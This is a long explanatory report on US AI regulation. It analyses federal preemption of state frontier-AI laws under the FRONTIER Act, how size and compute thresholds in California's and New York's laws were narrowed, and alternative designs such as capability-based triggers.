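### Should states govern their own agencies?

There is a good case for leaving these rules to the states. Voters can remove a governor whose agency wrongly stops their benefits, and state officials know their programmes better than OMB does. Some states run child protection themselves while others leave it to counties, so one set of procedures might not suit both. The Constitution prevents Congress from ordering state officials to carry out a federal programme, although Congress can attach conditions to grants.

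Thirty-eight states enacted roughly 100 AI laws in 2025, according to *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026), which also lists agencies' own use of AI among the main subjects of state bills. California's second inventory was much better than its first. Federal control might not be stricter, since federal agencies also classify their own systems and can waive their own safeguards.

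New York's two repeals are evidence on the other side, and so is the time it took Michigan to compensate people. But these individual cases do not show how often state systems go wrong. An independent auditor in California could help by picking 30 agencies at random from the 171 that ended up with no high-risk system in the inventory, then searching their contracts and software. If 15 or more of the 171 had missed a system, the auditor would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding none in the sample. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence that self-reporting now works.

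Unemployment insurance offers a more direct test, because the Department of Labor already has every state recheck a sample of its paid and denied claims. Researchers could compare wrongful denials before and after states adopt automated tools, in states with and without testing rules. If denials became no less accurate in the states without rules, there would be little reason for federal requirements. They would also need to know which decisions involved software and how often states later reversed those decisions. Michigan published those figures in 2017, two years after it stopped using the system that way.

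## Can federal limits on state law leave some developers under no rule?

States can change the rules for their own agencies at any time, but Congress can limit how far they regulate AI developers. Because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, Congress can stop states from regulating a subject at all, which lawyers call preemption.

Some federal laws set a minimum that states can exceed. Many states, for example, have a higher minimum wage than the federal one. Other federal laws bar states from adding requirements, which creates a gap if the bar also protects companies that the federal law doesn't regulate. If Congress required safety plans from the ten largest AI developers and barred states from requiring them from any developer, the eleventh-largest would not have to write one under federal or state law.

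Congress created a gap like this in health insurance in 1974, when it overrode state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. A state can require insurers to cover certain treatments, but it cannot require the same of an employer that pays its workers' medical bills itself. For decades, federal law had few rules on what those employers' plans had to cover.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, notes that when Congress has displaced state laws, it has typically replaced them with a substantive federal rule. A 2025 proposal would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without any federal replacement. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal duties for the largest developers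 in return for limits on state law.

### The June draft

Their first attempt was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on 4 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. For three years, it would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on how people use or deploy AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

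The draft's bar on state law covered the development of any model, but its frontier duties applied only to some developers of frontier models. Those duties would not have applied to Developer B, the invented company with a frontier model but little revenue, or to Developer C, whose model is far below the compute threshold. During the three years of the bar, no state could have written its own rules on how either company trained or tested its models.

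Some of the laws at risk did not concern catastrophes. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and part of AB 1008, a privacy law, according to a Roll Call report relayed by Your AI Reference (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) expected the draft to displace much more, almost certainly including Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions. The draft was less certain to override chatbot laws that protect children. Those laws apply to a chatbot's operator, but the operator may have to change how the model is trained to comply.

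This prediction depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Bullock expected them to look at a state law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. A California law regulated how slaughterhouses treated pigs that could not walk and banned them from selling the meat. The Court held that federal law overrode even the sales ban, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same logic, a state ban on selling models that had not passed a safety test would count as a rule on development.

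The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's text, which defined development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets safety thresholds. A frontier AI framework largely describes how a developer makes that decision.

### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

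The sponsors narrowed the bar before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text forbids states and local governments to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosures about catastrophic risk, including test results and how the developer manages the risk;
- audits and other outside checks on that work, including any approval a developer would need before training or releasing a model;
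- reports to government about safety or security incidents.

States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, and laws that protect minors. They could regulate deployers and users, as long as the rules did not impose duties on developers about building or releasing models. They could also set rules for the AI that their own governments buy and use, so a state could refuse to buy from a developer that had not passed an audit. California's training-data law would remain in force, because its disclosures do not concern catastrophic risk.

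The bill does not define "new". The word could mean duties that states create after the Act passes, in which case California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their frontier laws. It could also mean any duty beyond those in the Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names all three state laws as targets, so the sponsors evidently want to displace them. But courts give more weight to a statute's text than to a sponsor's summary, and a state could reasonably argue that its existing law is not new.

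A separate problem is that section 9 and the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" differ in scope. Section 9 refers to "an AI model" and covers any company that builds, trains or owns one, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier developer's* work with a *frontier model*. If a court applied that definition strictly, a rule about mass-casualty risk from a smaller model would not concern "catastrophic risk", and states could still require safety plans and audits for such models. That seems the better reading, because courts normally apply a statutory definition wherever the term appears. The argument against it is that Congress could easily have written "frontier model" in section 9 and did not.

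The incident clause is broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no requirement that the incident be catastrophic. Suppose a state ordered developers of diagnostic AI to report errors that had injured patients. Section 9 might block that order, although the federal bill requires no such report. A law requiring reports about all medical devices would be safer, because it would not target AI developers. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns of this kind of spillover into patient and consumer safety. (ARI, or Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group.)

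Section 9 does not mention safety standards themselves. On a plain reading, a state could forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but could not make the developer publish a safety plan. It would be odd for Congress to let states ban a model's release but not impose the less intrusive requirement to publish a plan. A court might still strike down a state ban if it obstructed the federal scheme.

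State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since section 9 deals with disclosures by developers, not by their employees. Those protections matter because, as ARI points out, the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### What would remain for A, B and C

The table assumes that section 9 would displace the three state frontier laws, as its sponsors intend. A and B each appear twice because A's federal tier depends on its AI spending over the past 36 months and B's depends on its revenue.

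| Developer | Federal duties under the bill | State duties it would lose | Could states add new duties on disclosure, audits or incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with $1.2 billion in AI spending | Framework, yearly audit, risk reports, transparency and incident reports | Frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports in three states; Illinois audit | No |
| A, with $900 million in AI spending | Transparency and incident reports | The same | No |
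| B, with over $50 million in revenue over 36 months | Framework, yearly audit, risk reports, transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports | No |
| B, with less revenue | Transparency and incident reports | Transparency and incident reports | No |
| C | None | None | Disputed for disclosure and audits; probably not for incident reports |

The clearest loss of coverage is for A with $900 million in spending. California now requires A to publish and follow a framework. Under the bill, A would not need a framework, and no state could require one. The EU's duties would still apply if A offered its model there.

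B's obligations would be at least as heavy as they are now, and it would face fines that the states reserve for large developers. But B would escape future state law. Massachusetts, for example, could not use the spending test in its House amendment to impose framework and audit duties on B.

C has no duties under the state frontier laws today, so the bill would not remove any. But California's legislature said in SB 53 that models like C's might need new legislation later. California could still require C to publish a safety plan under the strict reading of "catastrophic risk", but not under the broad one. In that case, C would be under no rule of this kind until Congress wrote one, since the Department of Commerce could only raise the compute threshold.

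### A year without a framework duty

Even a developer that the bill fully covers would have fewer duties for a while. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would displace state law as soon as the Act took effect, while many of the federal duties begin later. If Congress passed the same text and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the dates would be:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | States can no longer enforce the displaced duties; federal transparency reports begin |
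| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for the Department of Commerce to open its incident-reporting system and issue rules on frameworks |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must have published a framework and hired an auditor |
| One year after the first suitable verification organisation gets a licence | Very large developers must have hired one |

Large developers could therefore go a year with no legal duty to follow a framework, though California has required one since January 2026. For up to six months, they would also have no federal system for reporting most incidents, although they would have to tell the police about any that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model from the start, but would have fewer reports to help identify one.

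ARI objects to this timing and says the market for verification organisations will take years to develop. It also objects that section 9 never expires, unlike the June draft's three-year bar.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states on the grounds that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal rules or are otherwise unlawful.

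The order also told the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws. A state with such a law could lose money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, though only money that was not for building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants. The order asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to consider how federal disclosure standards and the federal ban on deceptive practices might override state rules.

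The order exempts child safety, data-centre infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI only from the legislation that it told White House advisers to draft for Congress. These exemptions do not limit the task force, though news reports often describe the order itself as exempting these areas.

An executive order directs federal agencies but does not repeal state law, so SB 53 has stayed in force. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid. Agencies can attach conditions to grants only where Congress has given them that power, and a state could challenge the conditions in court. The order imposes no safety duties on developers, so if the task force defeated a state frontier law, nothing would replace it and the coverage gap would widen.

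So far the federal government's court filings have concerned other subjects. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026, but the state replaced that law before it took effect and before the court decided any constitutional question. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement gives the court the government's view without making the government a party. In November the department created a separately named task force on AI misuse to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

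In March, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving some state authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Another federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

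### Congress since September 2026

Pressure on Congress grew in September, but there is no sign that either chamber has passed the FRONTIER Act. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (CBS News, 2026). Two days later, on 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) announced an appeal to House leaders from members of both parties. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law.

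House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A week later, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*).

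The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled Congress, where opponents of broad preemption might have more influence over the text.

### One national rule or many state rules?

AI companies have complained about the number of state bills, and in March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from 781 of them, most of which never became law. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). But the industry does not agree on what should replace state law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 because it offered no federal standard in exchange.

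For frontier developers, the cost of differing state laws is still small. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions and duties, so a developer can write one framework for all three and report incidents by the shortest deadline. The cost would rise if states began to require separate audits. If ten states each had their own list of approved auditors, a company might have to pay for ten audits of the same framework. Conflicting rules would be worse, because a developer could not satisfy them all by following the strictest.

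Some in the industry also argue that state AI laws are unconstitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it far more than the local benefits justify. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, has argued that some state AI laws could fail this test because they impose costs across the country for modest local gains.

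The argument looks weak against the frontier laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farms in other states. The frontier laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike, and publishing a safety plan costs little compared with training a frontier model. Even if the argument fails, Congress can use its power over commerce to override state laws.

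Supporters of state regulation say states can try out rules before the whole country adopts them. The FRONTIER Act supports this, since its transparency duties closely follow California's and its compliance audit resembles Illinois's. States can also correct mistakes, as Colorado did when it replaced its 2024 law before enforcing it. But a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one state's rule can change the product for the whole country. When that happens, researchers have no unaffected states for comparison, and California's legislators gain power over people who cannot vote for them.

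Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that states lack the staff and expertise to run a technical audit system. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the law sets only general standards for those auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient. In California, xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly. A federal agency could set minimum requirements for both audits and frameworks.

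Bullock also argues that, without a statute, federal officials will improvise. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use.

These are reasons to pass a federal law, but they do not settle how much state law it should displace. Bullock thought the June draft would do more harm than good as written, partly because it would block laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as models became more dangerous. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a weak federal law could stay in place for years with nothing to supplement it.

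### Barring states only where a federal duty exists

Bullock proposes "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed its preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues that the bill addresses, according to Capitol Releases.

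The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to matching state and federal law by subject, apart from the broad incident clause, but it does not match them by developer or date. To match them by developer, Congress could limit the ban on state framework requirements to companies that federal law requires to have a framework. California could then keep its rule for A with $900 million in spending, and Massachusetts could write one for B.

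The main objection is that Congress may have left smaller developers out on purpose. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". If states could regulate every developer that Congress left out, the largest companies would follow one national rule while smaller ones might face dozens of state rules. Fixed legal costs would make this especially hard on start-ups.

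Congress could reduce that problem by letting a smaller developer choose the federal framework and audit duties in exchange for protection from state ones. It could also decide openly that some developers should face no rule. The Constitution probably allows that, since the Supreme Court has accepted a law that stops states from regulating air fares, which Congress itself had largely stopped regulating. But Congress deregulated air fares because it expected competition to keep them low, and competition gives AI developers much less reason to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

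Matching state and federal duties by date would be easier. Congress could let each state duty continue until the corresponding federal duty began. This would add little burden for large developers because they already have to comply with California's law.

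## Why do thresholds attract exemptions?

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors deliberately exempted smaller developers from its heavier duties. Legislators in California and New York did the same, although their earlier drafts had applied full duties to more developers.

A numerical threshold is easy to bargain over, because a bill's sponsor can raise it from $100 million to $500 million as a concession without rewriting any of the duties. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such bargains tend to favour the regulated companies. A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each stand to lose a little. Suppose a higher threshold would save one developer $2 million a year but add $10 million a year to the expected harm from its models, spread across California's 40 million residents. The developer would have good reason to hire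 a lobbyist, but each resident would lose an average of only 25 cents a year and have little reason to lobby against the change.

Moving a threshold helps only the companies near it. Raising a revenue test from $100 million to $500 million exempts a developer that earns $300 million but not one that earns $10 billion. If Olson's argument explains the frontier laws, successive drafts should have narrowed, and the companies that gained, or their investors, should have asked for the changes. The legislative record supports the first prediction better than the second.

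### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's first frontier bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to CSIS, it also covered fine-tuned models above 10^25 operations and $10 million. Its duties were much heavier than those in the later law, SB 53. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

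Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Raising or lowering the compute threshold could not have met both objections, because the first calls for covering more models and the second for covering fewer uses.

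Critics also called the bill's compute threshold too rigid, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). That criticism was overstated. A new state board could have updated the bill's scope by regulation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

### How SB 53 became narrower

Wiener's next attempt started with a broad scope. The draft of 8 July 2025 had no revenue test, so it put every duty on any developer with a model above 10^26 operations. In its safety protocol, the developer also had to address its smaller models or explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. Developer A, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, would have had to account for a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, which the final law lets it ignore.

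The July draft also let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation, but the definition could cover only well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general had to report this promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. CSIS compares this clause to the EU's power to designate individual models. The comparison overstates the attorney general's power, because regulating those developers would have required a new law.

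On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test, with Wiener's agreement, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law. The committee also cited the doubts that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* raised about compute thresholds, but the report also warned against the usual measures of company size.

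The July draft included a finding that the compute threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". The committee's amendments appear to delete that sentence. If the finding was right, the bill hardly needed a second test to protect start-ups.

The amendments of 5 September went further, raising the revenue figure to $500 million, excluding models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to change the definition. They also replaced the clause on smaller developers with a requirement that the Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department may recommend covering smaller developers, but it has no specific duty to report on the risks they create.

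The same amendments excluded lawful federal activity and made some incidents, such as the theft of model weights, reportable only if they cause injury.

### Who asked for the changes in California?

The committee's September analysis attributes the amendments to "opposition concerns" without saying who raised each one. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, testified that the amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

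The main trade groups opposing the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that it should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They did not publicly ask for a higher revenue figure. In their letter, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), they cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. They represent some of the world's largest technology companies, which would be above either figure and would gain little from an exemption for smaller rivals.

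Anthropic, whose revenue was also well above the threshold, supported exempting smaller companies, saying they were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. No publicly known frontier developer seems to have had revenue between $100 million and $500 million at the time, so it is hard to say who gained from the increase. Future start-ups and their investors are the obvious candidates, but there is no public record that they asked for it.

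Legislators knew what they were leaving out. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, suggested that bad actors with less than $500 million in revenue would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that the bill had to strike a balance because start-ups lacked the resources of Google or OpenAI. But he had just told Dixon that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were so expensive that only a limited number of laboratories could train them.

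However, one change widened coverage. Under the July amendments, frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties, but the September text gave every frontier developer the basic ones.

### New York's cost test

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined large developers by their spending. A developer qualified if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. According to the National Law Review, a model counted as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

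In December 2025, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with SB 53's, with minimal changes. The report relied on two anonymous sources who had seen the proposal, and Hochul's spokesperson would not discuss the details. Hochul signed the original act that month, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, uses the $500 million revenue test and does not mention distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

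The published reason for the revenue figure is consistency with California. The reason for dropping the distillation clause is less clear. The law firm Jones Walker expected distilled models to stay covered, and CSIS guesses that legislators removed the clause because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models. A simpler explanation is that the Californian text Hochul wanted to copy had no such clause.

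Industry groups applied pressure. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, who had introduced the act and was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared Hochul.

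That is weak evidence of cause. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul, and the governor's spokesperson denied that donations affected decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had sought.

Removing the distillation clause probably mattered less than the clause's supporters feared. They wanted it to reach companies like DeepSeek, whose R1 model reportedly cost about $6 million. But the old act also covered only companies that had spent $100 million on frontier models, about 17 times R1's reported cost. A company whose only frontier model was R1 would not have been covered unless the total included its earlier experiments. The "teacher" model also had to meet the frontier definition itself, and GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, would not have.

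The new revenue test makes a bigger difference. The table compares two hypothetical developers that each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $224 million if chips rent for $2 an hour.

| Version | Developer B, with $20 million in revenue | A developer with $300 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | Full duties | Full duties |
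| SB 53, after the July committee amendments | No duties | Full duties |
| SB 53, as enacted | Basic duties | Basic duties |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Full duties | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Basic duties | Basic duties |

New York's rewrite also widened the law in one respect by dropping the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million. If the price of renting chips halved, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million. The new act would cover that model, which the old one would have excluded.

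California's figure has since spread to Illinois and to the Massachusetts Senate's bill. Wiener's compromise with opponents is now the usual starting point in other states. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 was meant to be "a floor" but was turning into a ceiling.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary at the Department of Commerce could raise the act's thresholds but not lower them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the official would review the thresholds every two years to decide only "whether an increase is warranted".

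The official must take into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. Inflation is a fair reason to raise the dollar figures, but better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halved every year because of better algorithms, the official could find at the first review that the threshold no longer covered the danger, and still be unable to act.

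At the same review, companies could argue that too many harmless models had passed 10^26. If the official raised the threshold to 10^27, Developers A and B, whose models used 2 × 10^26 operations, would no longer have any federal duties under the Act. States might then be able to require safety plans and audits from them, depending on which reading of "catastrophic risk" the courts adopted.

This arrangement closely fits Olson's argument. A company that wants less coverage has to persuade one official, while people who want more have to persuade both chambers of Congress and the president.

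There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Elected legislators may not want an agency to extend its own reach, and a start-up can plan more easily if it knows that only Congress can bring it under the law. SB 53's July draft did not let the attorney general add smaller developers either, but it would at least have required the attorney general to report the problem and propose a solution. The FRONTIER Act requires only a published decision on whether to raise each threshold.

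Although the federal text became narrower in other ways, the July bill gave basic duties to low-revenue developers that the June draft had left out.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Anthropic drew criticism from both sides over a bill it had been circulating in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

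David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, objected that Anthropic's draft bill covered too many companies. He said it treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

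Sacks has a point that the threshold would reach more start-ups as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, the cost would be about $4 million after three years. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Most AI start-ups build on other companies' models, and even Kumar and Manning forecast only 165 models worldwide above 10^25 by the end of 2028. If the draft also included a revenue or spending test, it would exempt many of the remaining start-ups, so we can't tell from the reported figure alone how many companies the draft would cover.

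Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web. The outside evaluators it relied on would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

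These complaints are compatible, because Sacks objected to how many companies the law would cover and the advocates objected to how little it would require of them. Anthropic's interest is also hard to infer from the threshold. A lower threshold would change little for the company, since its models are probably covered already, and could burden smaller competitors. Yet a year earlier Anthropic had supported California's exemption for smaller companies.

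### Do companies change size to avoid a rule?

Besides lobbying, a company can respond to a threshold by staying below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. For example, a firm of that size has had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and follow extra procedures for large layoffs.

Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The data show a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Without size-based laws, the number should fall smoothly as firm size increases.

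The economists built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and used it to work out how costly the laws must be to produce the observed pattern of firm sizes. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The total loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could adjust fully. Much of the difference comes from workers who lose their jobs when wages do not fall to offset the cost.

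Some of the bulge may come from firms under-reporting their staff. Researchers at INSEE, France's statistics office, found a smaller bulge in payroll declarations than in tax records.

The French result may not carry over to AI laboratories. A firm with 49 employees can often manage without a fiftieth, but a laboratory that cuts its training compute or turns away customers may fall behind its rivals. The duties are also cheap relative to a developer's spending. If a framework and an audit cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.3 percent of Developer B's annual spending of roughly $667 million. There are also too few frontier developers to detect a bulge just below a threshold statistically.

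Avoidance is most likely when a planned training run is already close to a threshold, because the developer loses little by stopping slightly early. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pre-training compute is just below the EU's threshold, but this is weak evidence of avoidance, because the estimate leaves out post-training and the other Chinese models with similar data do not cluster near the threshold.

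Developers might find it easier to adjust their estimates. The EU allows a 30 percent margin of error, so a company whose model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations could report 9 × 10^24.

### Are exemptions the price of passing a law?

Some exemptions can be explained without lobbying because they correct real mistakes. New York exempts academic research, so a university with a large endowment doesn't count as a large developer. SB 53 excludes information that is already public, so developers don't have to treat a model as a catastrophic risk for repeating a textbook.

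A narrow scope may also help a law pass. Illinois's SB 315 puts its heaviest duties only on the largest developers, and it passed the state House unanimously with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The American Innovators Network opposed it. SB 315 also requires outside audits, which California and New York had both dropped, so applying the duties to fewer developers may have helped its sponsors make them stronger.

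CSIS finds a similar pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and more modest ones have become law. Michigan's bill, which has a spending test with no revenue requirement, was still far from approval in June 2026. But the bills that failed usually imposed heavier duties as well as having a wider scope, so it is hard to tell which stopped them.

Wider versions of the California and New York bills won legislators' votes. The California committee approved SB 53 by 10 to 0 in July, when the revenue threshold was $100 million, and by 12 to 1 in September, when it was $500 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with its original spending test. Both bills needed a governor's signature, and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. Sponsors had good reason to accept a narrower law if they expected another veto.

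That explains why the sponsors conceded, but not why the governors' side wanted these particular limits. Newsom criticized SB 1047 in his veto message for ignoring smaller models, yet the law he signed a year later leaves them out too. It also imposes fewer requirements on a frontier developer that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

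## Which designs would leave fewer gaps?

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored small but dangerous models. Fixing that problem is harder than pointing it out, but researchers and legislators have proposed several designs that would replace or supplement a fixed threshold. To show what each design would change, this section uses developers A, B and C and one more invented case, a state benefits agency that buys a fraud-scoring tool from a vendor with 12 employees. Suppose that C's open-weight model hacks as well as the best closed models of six months earlier. The state frontier laws now impose full duties on A, basic duties on B, and no duties on C or the vendor.

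### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger applies a rule to any model that can do something dangerous, whatever it cost to build. AI companies already use such triggers in their voluntary safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's framework, which requires the company to upgrade its safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A law with a similar test for hacking could cover C, and it would exempt a large model that had no dangerous abilities.

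The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the rule applies until the developer has trained and tested the model. By then it is too late for duties that should have applied during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. Lawmakers also have to decide who must test. If every developer must, a student who trains a small model has to carry out one of the most expensive duties just to learn that the others don't apply. If testing is optional, a developer can avoid the rule by not testing.

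Tests can also miss abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that many techniques applied after training, such as better prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some match an increase of more than twentyfold. A model that fails a hacking test in March could therefore pass it in June without a new training run.

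Even a fairly good test misses some dangerous models and flags some harmless ones. Suppose 6 of 200 models are dangerous, and a test detects 80 percent of dangerous models but also flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It would probably find five of the six and flag about ten harmless models, so about two-thirds of the developers it brought under the law would have a good reason to appeal.

Existing capability thresholds are also too vague to put directly into a statute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic a score of 25 percent for defining its thresholds in numbers. Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, but its framework does not explain how the company would measure that acceleration.

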